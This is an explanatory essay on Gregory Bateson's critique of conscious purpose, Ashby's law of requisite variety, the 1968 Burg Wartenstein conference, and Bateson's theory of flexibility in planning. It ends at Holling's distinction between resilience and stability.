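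Bateson said that a parable is not data, and in this one he also leaves out the step that most needs explaining, which is how a habit of stacking boxes removes topsoil. The parable is more useful on blame. Adam acted on common sense, so when he finds himself in a mess he concludes that either he has sinned or somebody is punishing him. He does not see himself as part of the system that produced the mess. Bateson thought President Johnson was in the same position over Vietnam. He added that people plan over shorter periods during an emergency, and that short plans can bring on the next emergency, which makes planning itself a positive feedback loop.

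An experiment on managers' decisions comes closer to testing the claim about arcs. In 1989 the management scientist John Sterman reported on a game in which players run a supply chain for beer, from retailer to factory, and orders take several weeks to arrive. Customer demand rises once and then stays level. Players run short, order more, and pay too little attention to the beer already on its way. When it arrives, they have far too much. Their costs averaged about ten times what a good ordering rule would have produced, and players commonly blamed swings in customer demand that had not happened. This looks a lot like Adam's mistake, but the game involves only one kind of loop, and the players had limited information about the other firms.

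The problem gets worse when other parts of the loop have their own aims. Bateson borrowed an example from *Alice in Wonderland*, in which Alice plays croquet with a live flamingo as her mallet and a hedgehog as the ball. In an ordinary game of chance, players can't predict the outcome but know the possibilities, such as heads or tails. Alice cannot even list what might happen, because she and the flamingo do not understand each other. Bateson thought people who act on an ecosystem with distorted information about it are in a similar position.

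### Can a part control the whole?

Bateson draws a strong conclusion from this, that "the part can never control the whole". His example is Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, who thought he could control German opinion through a vast system of communication. To do so, he needed spies to tell him what people were saying about his propaganda, and he had to adjust it in response, so the public also influenced him.

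The SS security service compiled regular secret reports on the public mood during the war. But the need to listen does not show that a ruler lacks power. A driver controls the car better by responding to every bend in the road. The example shows only that control requires feedback. Guddemi's definition of power suits such cases better. One party has power over another if the second has to adapt to the first more than the first has to adapt to the second. Goebbels and the German public each adapted to the other, but a citizen who misjudged Goebbels risked prison, while Goebbels ran no such risk in misjudging a citizen.

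A theorem of Ashby's gives the best available support for Bateson's slogan. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* describes a game using a table in which each row is a disturbance, each column is a response, and each cell is the outcome. A disturbance occurs, and the regulator sees which one it is and chooses a response. Ashby assumes that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so the same response to two different disturbances always gives two different outcomes.

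Suppose there are 12 disturbances and 3 responses. Any particular outcome can appear at most 3 times in the whole table, once in each column, so the regulator can bring it about for at most 3 of the 12 disturbances. To cover all 12, it must therefore accept at least 12/3 = 4 different outcomes. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety, where variety means the number of distinct possibilities. On a logarithmic scale the division becomes a subtraction:

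variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses

In bits, the minimum is log₂ 12 − log₂ 3 = 2, which corresponds to the same 4 outcomes. Only a larger range of responses can lower it, and even then the regulator may fail, because the target outcome may not be in the right cells.

The minimum depends on the law's assumption about how often an outcome can appear in a column. If each outcome can appear up to 4 times, the minimum falls to 12/(3 × 4) = 1, and perfect regulation becomes possible with the same 3 responses. Outcomes repeat in this way whenever something absorbs disturbances without needing to tell them apart, as a tortoise's shell does. Heylighen and Joslyn's *The Law of Requisite Variety* (Principia Cybernetica Web) therefore rejects the popular version of the law, in which a controller always needs at least as much variety as its environment. It gives the example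 of a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its random movement, yet usually finds food and avoids poison in complicated surroundings.

Ashby's law limits regulators that have few responses, whether they are inside the system or outside it. It therefore does not prove that a part can never control the whole. A governor, for example, is a small part of a steam engine and controls the engine's speed. A regulator can also succeed under the law if all 4 of the remaining outcomes are acceptable. The law supports the more modest claim that a person with few responses cannot determine everything that happens in a society or a forest, where there are many disturbances and many of the differences between outcomes matter.

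Ashby also applied the law to dictators. He calculated that Hitler amounted to "just 1 man-power" as a regulator, although people commonly said his control of Germany was total. Ashby added that this still had to be tested. The figure doesn't account for two things a dictator can do. He can recruit thousands of officials and informers, who add to his range of responses even if they have aims of their own. He can also ban parties and newspapers, which reduces the variety he faces.

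### What technology adds

Bateson argued in 1967 that there was new reason to worry about planning this way, even if people had always done it. The power of conscious purpose over the environment had changed rapidly in the previous hundred years, he said, and was changing faster as technology advanced. Human beings could now wreck themselves and their surroundings "with the very best of conscious intentions".

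Bateson connected this with the unusual way humans adapt. An organism faced with cold can change itself or its surroundings. Most adaptations in evolution have been changes to the organism, but people mostly change their surroundings. They create cities for themselves, and then fields of corn, batteries of hens and colonies of laboratory rats, each of which is close to being an ecosystem with one species in it. Bateson also thought modern companies and other organizations make the problem worse, because they expect their members to think only of the organization's purposes.

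The steam engine governor offers one precise model of this amplification. When it corrects too strongly, the engine's speed swings more and more widely, even if the person who set it understands the engine as well as before. Similarly, with stronger tools, the same mistake about timing does more damage. Guddemi adds that people who draw their food and materials from many distant places no longer feel the effects of what they do to any one place. The signal to stop then comes late or never, which makes the swings worse. He suggests that some traditional societies lived in better balance with their surroundings because they were too weak to ignore them, and that wiser ideas may have had little to do with it.

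The damage can also occur without modern technology. Bateson wrote in 1970 that the relationship between people and their environment had been growing less stable since the introduction of metals, the wheel and writing, and he cited the deforestation of Europe and the man-made deserts of the Middle East. Yet in testimony to a Hawaii State Senate committee that year, he listed technological progress as one of three necessary causes of the environmental crisis, along with population growth and mistaken ideas about nature. Each strengthened the others, so he hoped that correcting any one would be enough. He thought people might steer technological progress but could not stop it, and that the only practical place to begin was with the mistaken ideas.

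### Would better models cure the fault?

An obvious objection to the whole argument is that planners who overlook loops should include them in their models. Maxwell worked out why governors fail, and Richardson wrote both sides of an arms race into his equations. Both used conscious, purposive thought, as did Bateson in drawing his own diagrams. Consciousness can evidently represent a circuit, even if it does not usually do so.

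The response to ozone depletion shows that such analysis can also guide action. Engineers introduced chlorofluorocarbons around 1930 as substitutes for toxic refrigerants, and they were safe for people near the refrigerator. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that these gases would rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone. Governments agreed to limit them in 1987, and the ozone layer is now slowly recovering. The introduction of chlorofluorocarbons is the kind of case Bateson's lecture describes, but it was also conscious analysis that found the links the engineers had missed.

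Bateson would probably answer by stressing the word "unaided", which he used repeatedly. In the essay on art, he wrote that purposive reason does harm when it is unaided by such things as art, religion or dreams. He did not object to analysis as such. In 1970 he brought ecological theory to planners from the New York mayor's office, and he thought a healthy civilization might well need computers and complex communication devices. But he would probably say that modelers choose their variables for a purpose, so the bias returns when they decide what to leave out.

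He also worried about what happens to a model once people use it. In a section he added to his paper after the meeting with the New York planners, he wrote that "we are not outside the ecology for which we plan". A plan to restructure a great city would pass through hundreds of people and dozens of committees over ten to thirty years, and those people might carry it out for reasons that had nothing to do with the original insight. He thought selling the plan with superficial arguments would be a mistake, because its ideas mattered more than the plan itself.

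Bateson is right that conscious purpose leaves out parts of the system, but every description does, including his own. An omission matters if the missing links feed back strongly enough to upset the system, and people can investigate that by comparing a model's predictions with what happens. His worry about committees is harder to answer, because a better model doesn't change people's reasons for using it.

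In the position paper, Bateson proposed love, the arts, contact with animals and the natural world, and religion as correctives. These activities involve more of the mind than its conscious purposes. Following the philosopher Martin Buber, he hoped people might relate to a society or a forest as they would to another person instead of as an object. He doubted that LSD would work as a corrective, because it seemed to him to replace one partial view with another, and the difficulty was in combining them. He gave no evidence that people who practice an art or a religion make better plans, and he wrote that contact with nature brings wisdom only "perhaps" and "sometimes".

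Guddemi quotes a stronger statement by the anthropologist Roy Rappaport, that knowledge "can never replace respect" in people's dealings with ecosystems. Guddemi takes this to mean that people cannot rely on a predictive model to decide what to do in every case, which is surely right. But people need knowledge as well as respect. More cautious refrigerator manufacturers might have asked earlier where their gases went, but they would still have needed chemistry to identify which gases to stop making.

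## The 1968 Burg Wartenstein conference

Bateson wrote his position paper for people who could test it against their own fields. In July 1968 he brought together biologists, psychologists, cyberneticians and others at Burg Wartenstein, a castle south of Vienna. The Wenner-Gren Foundation, an American funder of anthropology, held its conferences there. For eight days the participants discussed whether conscious planning damages the systems people live in, and what someone who accepts Bateson's argument should do.

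### The participants and the record

The table lists the main participants, most of whom returned for a second meeting a year later. The Wenner-Gren Foundation's record of the second meeting, *The Moral and Aesthetic Structure of Human Adaptation*, is easy to mistake for the 1968 list.

| Participant in 1968 | Field | Returned in 1969 |
|---|---|---|
| Gregory Bateson (chair) | Anthropology | Yes |
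| Mary Catherine Bateson | Linguistics and anthropology | Yes |
| Frederick Attneave | Psychology of perception | No |
| Barry Commoner | Biology | Yes |
| Gertrude Hendrix | Mathematics education | No |
| Anatol Holt | Computer science | Yes |
| W. T. Jones | Philosophy | No |
| Bert Kaplan | Psychology | Yes |
| Peter Klopfer | Zoology | Yes |
| Warren McCulloch | Neurophysiology and cybernetics | Yes |
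| Horst Mittelstaedt | Biological control systems | Yes |
| Gordon Pask | Cybernetics and teaching machines | Yes |
| Bernard Raxlen | Psychiatry | No |
| Theodore Schwartz | Anthropology | Yes |

Conferences at the castle normally had no audience. Participants lived there together and read each other's papers beforehand, so they could spend the sessions talking.

Bateson promised in a footnote to his position paper (reproduced in Soltech Designs' *Note to File*, 2021) that Knopf would publish the proceedings. The book that came out in 1972 was *Our Own Metaphor*, which his daughter Mary Catherine subtitled "A Personal Account". She wrote it as a story about a conversation and included her own reactions. She wanted to show how people's ideas changed as they talked, whereas a volume of papers would have recorded what they thought when they arrived. But readers depend on the choices of one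 participant, who was also the chairman's daughter, so the book is better evidence of what the group discussed than of who won an argument.

Sweeting (2025) recounts in *Planning Organizations in Relation to Their Purposes* that Ranulph Glanville, who led the American Society for Cybernetics from 2009 to 2014, cited the 1968 meeting as a precedent for the society's experiments with conferences built around conversation.

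### Pollution, machines and diagrams

Commoner's subject was pollution. In those years he was studying how nitrogen moves through soil and water, and this work provides a better example of Bateson's argument than the boxes in the garden. A city treats its sewage because rotting waste uses up the oxygen in a lake. The treatment breaks the waste down into nitrates and phosphates, which feed algae. When the algae die and rot, they use up the oxygen that the treatment was meant to save. The engineers had traced the process only as far as the outlet pipe and missed this feedback.

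McCulloch and Pask discussed purposive machines and control. McCulloch had shown in a 1945 paper that a small network of nerve cells with loops in it can have circular preferences. An animal with such a network might choose food over a mate, a mate over safety, and safety over food. The animal always acts purposefully, but it has no highest purpose because its preferences cannot be ranked.

This supports Bateson's view that a mind can work without one part always in control. But circular preferences can harm the animal. If it is willing to give up a little of something each time it trades for an option it prefers, someone can keep trading with it around the circle until it has none left.

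Pask built teaching machines, including one that trained keyboard operators and made the exercises harder or easier according to their mistakes. In a 1969 paper, he distinguished systems whose goals an observer has to infer, such as a thermostat, from systems that can state their goals and accept new ones, such as a student. The distinction matters here because planners, such as engineers, belong to the second group, and other people can persuade them that they have the wrong aim.

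Mittelstaedt distinguished two ways of improving an action, feedback and calibration, and Bateson later used the distinction in *Mind and Nature*. A person aiming a rifle uses feedback when he sees the error and corrects it before firing. A person shooting at a flying bird with a shotgun has no time for this and must rely on calibration, in which earlier hits and misses during practice have changed how he shoots. Bateson's correctives, such as art and religion, make more sense as calibration. Years of reading poetry might change what an engineer thinks to ask, even though a poem won't tell the engineer where the nitrate goes.

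Hendrix had evidence that putting knowledge into words can make it less useful. In a 1947 experiment, she taught three small groups of students that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*², so 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. She told one group the rule. Another group worked it out and then stated it, and the third worked it out but never put it into words. When the students later met problems where the rule would help, those who had never stated it did best. Her groups were too small for the result to be conclusive, and later research on discovery teaching gave mixed results. Still, her experiment comes closer to testing Bateson's claim that consciousness affects the rest of the mind than anything in his own paper.

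Holt wanted a formal way of describing processes. He was introducing American computer scientists to Petri nets, diagrams invented by the German mathematician Carl Adam Petri. A Petri net has circles for conditions and bars for events. An event can happen only when all the conditions leading into it hold. The event then ends those conditions and starts others. A diagram of a harvest might show a ripe crop and fertile soil before the event, and stored grain and poorer soil after it. To allow a second harvest, the diagram would need another event that restores the soil.

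Holt also proposed a bumper sticker against nouns. A noun such as "lake" makes it easy to forget the processes that sustain the lake. His notation would help a planner see loops, but if the planner leaves out the soil, the diagram will show harvests continuing forever.

### Can anyone act on the argument?

If planning damages the systems people depend on, a plan to stop the damage may damage them too. The group returned to this problem several times, and Commoner had good reason to resist Bateson's caution.

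In 1958 Commoner had helped found a citizens' committee in St. Louis that collected about 300,000 baby teeth. Researchers found rising amounts of strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear tests, in the teeth. The results helped build support for the 1963 treaty in which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up testing in the atmosphere. The campaign pursued a narrow goal through publicity, and it is hard to see what harm it did.

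Commoner and Bateson also disagreed about causes. In *The Closing Circle* (1971), Commoner blamed pollution mainly on technologies that industry had adopted since the Second World War, such as detergents and synthetic fertilizers. A government can regulate detergents without changing anyone's idea of the mind, but Bateson wanted to begin with people's ideas.

According to Harries-Jones, Bateson urged the members of both the 1968 and 1969 meetings not to issue press communiqués. His distrust of campaigns came partly from experience. During the Second World War he worked for the Office of Strategic Services, the American intelligence agency. Guddemi reports that he believed in the war's larger purpose but was deeply disillusioned by the deception he took part in. In the 1950s he saw people justify manipulating and lobotomizing psychiatric patients by claiming it was in the patients' interest.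 He thought public relations could similarly damage understanding between people, even when activists used it against those in power.

This leaves Bateson open to the charge of quietism, the view that people should accept events instead of trying to change them. Even Guddemi, who defends him, writes that Bateson subjected the desire to fix things immediately to "a kind of Taoist double bind". People who see the damage want to act, but according to the theory, their urge to act is part of the problem. Choosing not to act, while nitrate continues to flow into the lake, can also have consequences that run through feedback loops.

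Bateson's best answer is that he objected only to unaided purpose. If he had condemned all planning, his advice would have contradicted itself, since following it requires a plan. The more limited claim avoids this contradiction but gives less guidance, because someone who accepts it may still ban a pesticide or sign a petition, and must judge case by case whether the plan is too narrow.

Guddemi offers a different defense, arguing that conversation and careful investigation are themselves ways of acting, and perhaps more fruitful than urgent action based on unexamined assumptions. This is persuasive when people do not understand a problem, but much weaker when they understand it well enough and the obstacle is a company that profits from the damage.

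Bateson's conduct also counts against the charge of quietism. In 1970 he wrote to the office of Hawaii's governor that it was necessary to convert 50 to 100 leading citizens to a new way of thinking, and that "the politics of drastic change" should wait until then. He recommended small seminars for this. But the proposal was itself an act of conscious purpose, with a target, a method and an order of steps. Bateson gave no reason to think that the converted citizens would act more wisely than Commoner's committee.

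A more promising answer came from work Bateson and Mead had done during the war. In 1942 Mead contrasted keeping to a direction with drawing up "finished blue prints of the future". Sweeting finds the same approach in a letter Bateson wrote to Mead in 1944, while stationed in Ceylon. He was planning a program to train students of culture and concentrated on how it should grow. New members had to join slowly enough to absorb its way of thinking, and he considered the proportions of teachers to students and of fieldwork to teaching. Such a plan limits the rate of change and leaves the final form open.

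Even so, the letter shows how easily urgency returns. Bateson feared that unscrupulous people would be quicker to use the new social science, and he wondered whether to push it "down the throats" of men of good will first. He also worried that his program would grow too fast. He had not yet developed his critique of purpose, but he already faced the conflict that divided him from activists in 1968. Moving slowly protects a system from the planner's mistakes but gives an advantage to anyone who doesn't wait.

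### What the correctives are supposed to do

Bateson meant his correctives (love, the arts, contact with nature and religion) to change the person who plans, though they can look like an escape from practical questions. In his London lecture he also recommended humility, as part of a scientific philosophy rather than as a moral principle. If no part of a system can know the whole, a planner who expects to be wrong has a more accurate picture than one who doesn't.

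In the position paper, Bateson illustrated this with the Book of Job. Job, a pious and successful man, loses everything and cannot understand why. God answers him from a whirlwind with questions about the stars, the sea and the birth of wild goats. Bateson took the speech as a rebuke to Job's purposiveness and common sense. The speech does draw attention to a world beyond Job's own bargain with God. But God also silences Job, whereas a planner needs to be able to question critics in return.

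Mary Catherine Bateson gave a clearer account of how art might help. She argued that people can perceive a complicated pattern in the world only if they can find comparable complexity in themselves. Poetry gives them access to more of that complexity than ordinary prose does, so each person can serve as a metaphor for a larger system, an idea that gave her book its title. Her account explains how a reader might come to recognize an ecosystem as a web of relations, but comparing an ecosystem to a person could also mislead, because a forest has no brain or skin.

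A further difficulty is that taking up art or religion in order to plan better turns them into tools. The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster discussed similar cases in *Sour Grapes* (1983). Some states, such as sleep and spontaneity, are harder to reach when a person aims at them directly. People can still arrange conditions that favor them, such as by going to bed at a regular hour. A city could likewise teach music and protect a nearby wood without demanding better planners in return. Using the correctives this way need not contradict Bateson's argument, but it means giving up control over when they will work.

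### The meetings after 1968

Bateson called the second meeting, held 19–28 July 1969, "The Moral and Aesthetic Structure of Human Adaptation". In a memorandum for it, he asked whether people should deal with the ecological crisis by extending moral rules to nature or by learning to perceive it better. Harries-Jones cites sustainable development as a later example of the moral approach, because under it each generation should leave the next an equal share of the environment's benefits. Bateson leaned toward perception, which he called aesthetics. People experience nature as beautiful or ugly without deciding to, and he suspected that they could learn something about an ecosystem's condition from this response.

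Beauty and ugliness are unreliable guides to a system's health. Lakes damaged by acid rain are often beautifully clear because little remains alive in them. Bateson allowed that something monstrous might be a symptom of a system's attempt to cure itself. If ugliness can be a sign of either disease or recovery, people need another way to tell them apart.

Two of the newcomers in 1969 could have strengthened his case. The anthropologist Roy Rappaport had just published *Pigs for the Ancestors* (1968), a study of the Tsembaga, a group of about 200 people in New Guinea. Their pigs multiplied between wars until they were invading gardens and the women who fed them complained. The community then held a long festival and sacrificed many pigs to its ancestors, which reduced the herd from about 170 to about 75. The community could begin another war only after the festival. Religion seems to regulate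 pigs, land and fighting here without anybody planning it. But Rappaport had observed only one festival, and a single cycle can't show that the ritual keeps the herd within safe limits over generations.

In *The Art of Judgment* (1965), the British lawyer and administrator Geoffrey Vickers criticized the idea that policy consists of pursuing goals. He argued that people who govern mostly try to keep relationships within acceptable limits over time. A hospital board, for instance, never finishes balancing costs, staff and patients. On this view, a person can act deliberately without choosing an end and working backward from it, which is much of what Bateson needed for his critique of conscious purpose. But somebody still has to decide which limits are acceptable, and the people affected may disagree.

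Harries-Jones calls the 1969 meeting a failure, though he thinks it pushed Bateson toward the study of aesthetics. McCulloch died that September. In October 1970 Bateson chaired a five-day conference in New York with planners from Mayor John Lindsay's office, and he wrote a paper for it on his theory of flexibility. In the paper he complained that planners were paid to make harmful trends more comfortable, which could cause deeper damage later.

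Officials often had trouble following Bateson. One administrator at the Oceanic Institute in Hawaii, where Bateson worked, asked him to "put up with my obtuseness" and explain what the institute should support. Bateson did, but the administrator left that part of the argument out of his report. Even a sympathetic official could not turn the theory into a program, which was a more ordinary obstacle to action than the paradox of purpose.

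In 1977 Bateson looked back in a short piece, "Our Own Metaphor: Nine Years After", which *A Sacred Unity* reprints. By then he was writing more about perception than purpose. He held that a person's epistemology "must always come between me and my organic perception of the world", and that it likewise shapes self-knowledge. The psychologist Adelbert Ames had convinced him of this with demonstrations in which people could not help seeing things that were not there.

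This widens the 1968 argument but weakens its case against purpose in particular. If assumptions shape everyone's perception, they also shape an artist's or a believer's, so the correctives cannot offer an undistorted view of the whole. They can still help a planner who compares what they reveal with the plan's assumptions.

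## Flexibility and the maximizing of single variables

In "Ecology and Flexibility in Urban Civilization", a paper he wrote for New York's planners in 1970, Bateson asked them to look after the city's flexibility, which he defined as uncommitted potential for change, as well as their goals. He advised them to pay less attention to whether a quantity such as population was rising or falling, and more to how much flexibility the city still had.

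### Limits and the budget

The theory starts from Ashby's account of survival in *Design for a Brain* (1952). An animal's essential variables are those most closely tied to staying alive, and the animal survives as long as each one stays within its limits. Cutting a man's hair from four inches to one is trivial, but if his systolic blood pressure drops from 120 millimeters of mercury to 30, he will soon die. Bateson applied this to cities and ecosystems as well. Every variable has an upper and a lower limit of tolerance, and going beyond either causes discomfort, illness and finally death.

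When stress pushes a variable close to one of its limits, the system is "up tight" in that respect, a phrase Bateson took from the youth culture of the time. The loss of flexibility then spreads to other variables. A city whose reservoirs are nearly empty cannot take in many new residents or let a brewery expand, even if it has plenty of housing and the brewery has plenty of customers.

Bateson described flexibility as a budget that is "fractionating" instead of subtractive. Three variables with four free positions each allow 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations. Pinning one variable to a single position leaves 16, and then halving the range of another leaves 8. The halving removes 8 combinations because it comes second, but it would have removed 32 if it had come first. A ten-dollar purchase, by contrast, takes ten dollars out of a budget no matter when the buyer makes it.

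The main difficulty is that restrictions can overlap or conflict, not that their effects multiply. Logarithms turn the multiplication back into subtraction. In bits, the three totals are 6, 4 and 3, and each restriction removes the same number of bits in either order. In a 1963 essay on evolution, Bateson considered an animal whose body has to adjust to two mutations. It can live only in states compatible with both. If each mutation alone leaves 32 of 64 possible states, the two together might leave all 32, or 16, or none, depending on whether they require similar, unrelated or opposite adjustments. A planner who checks ten projects separately can therefore approve them all even though the city cannot carry out all ten.

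Bateson admitted in the same essay that he knew of no evidence that bodies use up flexibility in this way. He also allowed for an exception when several independent circuits control the same variable, since the amounts of flexibility they use may simply add together.

A body can recover some flexibility by making slower, deeper changes. Bateson's example was a man who goes from sea level to 10,000 feet, where he pants and his heart races. He needs these emergency responses just to stay there, so he has less in reserve for another emergency. Bateson wrote that once the man acclimates, the panting and racing stop and are available for other emergencies. This is roughly right about the heart, but acclimated people still breathe more than they did at sea level. The deeper changes also take longer to reverse when the man comes down. Habits are similar in that they save attention but are hard to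 drop.

### The acrobat

An acrobat on a high wire stays up by moving his arms. If a lean grows by half every second when he does nothing, and his arm movements take off 0.8 degrees for each degree of lean, a lean of 1 degree shrinks to 0.7, 0.49 and 0.34 degrees over three seconds. If somebody ties his arms, it grows to 1.5, 2.25 and 3.4 degrees, and he falls. Ashby had argued in *Design for a Brain* that, in general, fixing one variable in a stable system may make the rest unstable.

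Bateson thought American law was reducing the flexibility that society needs to stay stable. Legislators find it easy to regulate the details of behavior but hard to regulate the basic principles on which a society depends. As laws multiply, people lose small freedoms, but society becomes no safer from collapse. He called this trend "at least arguable" and gave no measurements. Some detailed rules also increase freedom. For example, a law that makes everyone drive on the same side of the road fixes one variable and lets people travel much faster.

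The comparison also leaves open which variables are the arms and which is the wire. In 1971 the magazine Radical Software printed an early version of the paper, with a section on this problem that is not in the book. There Bateson responded to the sociologist Richard Sennett, who had recommended the disorder of mixed city neighborhoods as a way to help young people mature. Bateson wrote that flexibility was not "an absolute value" and asked what it was for. He answered that it should protect the family, the school and the church, because they pass a culture on to the next generation. A reformer who wanted to change those institutions would choose a different wire, and the theory gives no way to decide between the two choices.

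### Why spare room disappears

Bateson thought unused flexibility tends not to last. Many parts of a society grow through positive feedback, so they expand into any available room. If a variable stays near the middle of its range for long enough, other variables narrow that range. For example, when a river has not flooded for forty years, people build houses on the flood plain, and the next flood will ruin them.

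Roads provide some evidence for this. The economists Gilles Duranton and Matthew Turner found in 2011 that driving in American cities increased roughly in proportion to the length of interstate highway lanes, so new lanes did little to relieve congestion. But the extra drivers were making trips they wanted to make. People often build spare capacity in order to use it, and using it up becomes a danger only when they also need it for an emergency.

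Bateson wrote that people can protect flexibility only by exercising it or by controlling whatever encroaches on it. For example, a town could let a river flood some fields every few years, or it could ban building there. He thought his civilization relied too much on bans and could do more to encourage people to use the freedoms they had.

### Several causes and early signals

Living things also protect themselves by having several causes for the same action, which Bateson called multiple determination. People eat because of appetite, habit and social custom, so they will usually eat even if one of these fails. Bateson thought engineered products were less robust because they are designed to meet specified needs much more directly.

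Ashby's account of blood sugar shows how this works in the body. The concentration has to stay between about 0.06 and 0.18 percent. When it falls below about 0.07, the adrenal glands release adrenaline, which makes the liver turn its stores into sugar. Falling blood sugar also stimulates the appetite. When the concentration is too high, insulin makes the liver remove sugar from the blood, the muscles and skin take some up, and the kidneys excrete some of the excess. Ashby counts five activities with the same final effect.

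Bateson also wanted planners to learn from the breathing reflex, whose warning signal is harmless in itself. The signal is carbon dioxide, which the body produces as it uses oxygen, so a buildup normally means that oxygen is running low. But the reflex works only in certain surroundings. Ashby noted that breathing harder lowers the body's carbon dioxide only if the air contains less than 5 percent of it. In a tank filled with nitrogen, a worker breathes out carbon dioxide as usual, feels no alarm, and passes out from lack of oxygen.

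Bateson presented this as a general rule of biology, but the body does not always follow it. Low blood sugar can kill, yet the body responds to it directly, starting at 0.07 percent rather than 0.06. Panting at 10,000 feet is also a response to low oxygen, since there is no excess carbon dioxide to cause it. The correction must start early enough. A harmless signal can trigger it in time, but so can a safety margin on the dangerous variable itself, as when a city restricts water use while its reservoirs are still 40 percent full.

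### Maximizing and keeping within a range

Bateson described how a civilization can go extinct by losing flexibility. It adopts courses of action that help in the short term but become rigid and later prove disastrous. He wrote that this is "more surely lethal" when people choose their actions to maximize single variables. This sentence and the passage on breathing are missing from the version in Radical Software, so he probably added them when he revised the paper for the book.

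He did not explain why maximizing is worse, but the 64 combinations suggest a reason. Keeping the first variable in the upper half of its range leaves 32 of them, and holding it at its highest position leaves 16. If the quantity someone wants to maximize also depends a little on the other two variables, reaching the maximum means fixing those as well, which may leave only one combination. Someone content with a range can stop earlier and leave the other variables free.

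Bateson's second reason, given in *Mind and Nature*, is that nothing an organism needs is good in unlimited amounts. Calcium and oxygen each have an optimum, above which they become toxic. Bateson suspected that money too might become toxic to its owners, although people suppose that more of it is always better. A reviewer of the book objected that, other things being equal, a plant does better the more seeds it produces. Other things are seldom equal, since a plant with a fixed supply of food can make more seeds only by making each one smaller. But the objection does show that Bateson's rule applies to the means of reproductive success and not to reproductive success itself, which has no optimum. By the same reasoning, people could safely maximize a quantity that already included everything they cared about. In practice they maximize a measurable proxy for what they want, and proxies can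 fail in ways that Goodhart's law describes.

Bateson illustrated the danger of maximizing a single variable with a fable about a geneticist who creates a horse twice as long, high and thick as a normal one. It weighs eight times as much, but its skin and the cross section of its windpipe are only four times as large. It overheats, pants constantly and needs a crane to get to its feet.

Meat chickens are a similar case from real life. In 2014 Martin Zuidhof and his colleagues compared a 2005 commercial breed with a strain that breeders had not selected since 1957. On the same feed, the modern birds weighed more than four times as much at eight weeks. Selection for fast growth also contributed to lameness and heart failure, which fits Bateson's 1963 expectation that highly selected breeds would be delicate and need protection from stress. But breeders did not have to give up selection, because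 they could add leg and heart health to the traits they selected for. The chickens are also in no danger of extinction as long as farmers house and feed them.

### Efficiency, redundancy and resilience

Efficiency is output per unit of input, and it often competes with flexibility. In Bateson's example, a telephone exchange with nearly all its circuits in use is at its most rigid, because one more call would probably jam it. Delays also rise steeply as a system nears its limit. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, customers arrive at random and a clerk takes an average of ten minutes to serve each one. If the clerk is busy half the time, customers spend an average of 20 minutes waiting and being served. That average rises to 100 minutes when the clerk is busy 90 percent of the time, and to 1,000 minutes at 99 percent.

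Redundancy means having spare parts that do the same job. A second identical pump protects a waterworks against a breakdown, but it doesn't help with a pollutant that neither pump can remove. In a 1970 lecture, Bateson wrote that the genetic variety of a wild population gives it a built-in readiness for change. A field of genetically identical plants has much redundancy but little of this readiness, so a disease that can kill one plant can kill them all.

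Resilience is the capacity to keep functioning or recover after a disturbance. Guddemi treats Bateson's work on flexibility as a theory of resilience and compares Bateson's view of nature with that of the ecologist C. S. Holling. Flexibility and resilience are closely related, but flexibility is a means to resilience and does not guarantee it, since an acrobat whose arms are free to move can still panic and fall.

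### Can anyone measure it?

People can measure flexibility when they know a variable's limits, as when a hospital counts its empty beds. Measuring it for a whole city is much harder. Ashby identified an animal's essential variables by disturbing each one and watching whether it recovered, but nobody can test New York that way. The number of combinations also depends on how finely the observer divides each variable. If one observer distinguishes eight positions of a variable and another distinguishes four, the first counts twice as many combinations in the same system. One system is clearly more flexible than another if it can do everything the other can and more, but most comparisons aren't that simple. Planners can therefore use the idea of a flexibility budget as a reminder to ask which variables a project will constrain, but they can't use it to calculate how much flexibility is left.

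Without a common measure, it is also hard to know when specialization is worth the loss of flexibility. The answer depends largely on how often conditions change. Suppose a specialist species doubles in a good year and falls to a tenth in a bad one, while a generalist grows by 30 percent in a good year and shrinks by 20 percent in a bad one. With one bad year in ten, the specialist grows 51-fold over the decade and the generalist about 8-fold. With three bad years, the specialist falls to 13 percent of its starting number, while the generalist triples. Bateson argued similarly in 1963 that constant stress favors fixed genetic control and variable stress favors adjustment by the individual. Planners rarely know how many bad years are coming, which is a reason to keep more flexibility than recent experience seems to require.

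### Who protects the spare room?

Bateson saw that his advice put the ecologist in an awkward position, because the ecologist has to create flexibility and then "exert authority" to stop people from using it up. Bateson wrote that the ecologist's recommendations on this point "must be tyrannical", though he thought them less so overall than those of most welfare planners.

This brings back some of the control he criticized. The ecologist still has to choose which variables to protect and where their limits are, and he sees only part of the system, like everyone else. Limiting what people may use up interferes less than deciding what they should do with the rest. A ban on building on a flood plain leaves people free to live elsewhere. But limits like this also hurt some people, such as families who can't afford higher ground.

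Bateson's own example shows how dangerous this authority could be. He traced the troubles of his time partly to people's refusal to tolerate epidemics and famine, which he called age-old correctives for excess population. Since 1970, world population has more than doubled from about 3.7 billion, while famine has killed far fewer people than in earlier decades. Birth rates have also fallen by about half, partly because parents whose children survive tend to have fewer. A planner with the power to act on Bateson's diagnosis could have let a great many people die to protect flexibility that was available in other ways.

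The people who use a resource can sometimes limit its use themselves. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described the Swiss village of Törbel, where a rule from 1517 allowed residents to graze only as many cows on the shared summer pasture as they could feed through the winter. The villagers enforced the limit on each other and could see the condition of the grass. A city of eight million has no arrangement this simple for its water, because most residents never see the reservoir.

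## Does narrow control wreck ecosystems? The evidence

Bateson supported his case against narrow planning mainly with analogies and single examples. Ecologists have since recorded more than a thousand attempts to control one species or hazard. Researchers can use these records to study how often such control does serious damage, and under what conditions.

### Resilience and stability

The ecologist C. S. Holling reached a conclusion close to Bateson's from field data. *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (Holling, 1973) distinguishes two often confused properties, and a system can have much of one and little of the other. Stability is the ability to return to an equilibrium after a temporary disturbance, and a system is more stable the faster it returns and the less it fluctuates. Resilience is the ability to absorb changes and keep the same relationships among populations.

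Holling pictured a ball rolling in a bowl with a slice cut out of its side. Stability depends on how quickly the ball settles at the bottom. Resilience depends on the width of the bowl and the height of the gap's lowest point. Holling used the term "domain of attraction" for the region from which the ball still returns to the bottom. Someone who watches the ball only near the bottom can measure its stability but cannot detect the gap.

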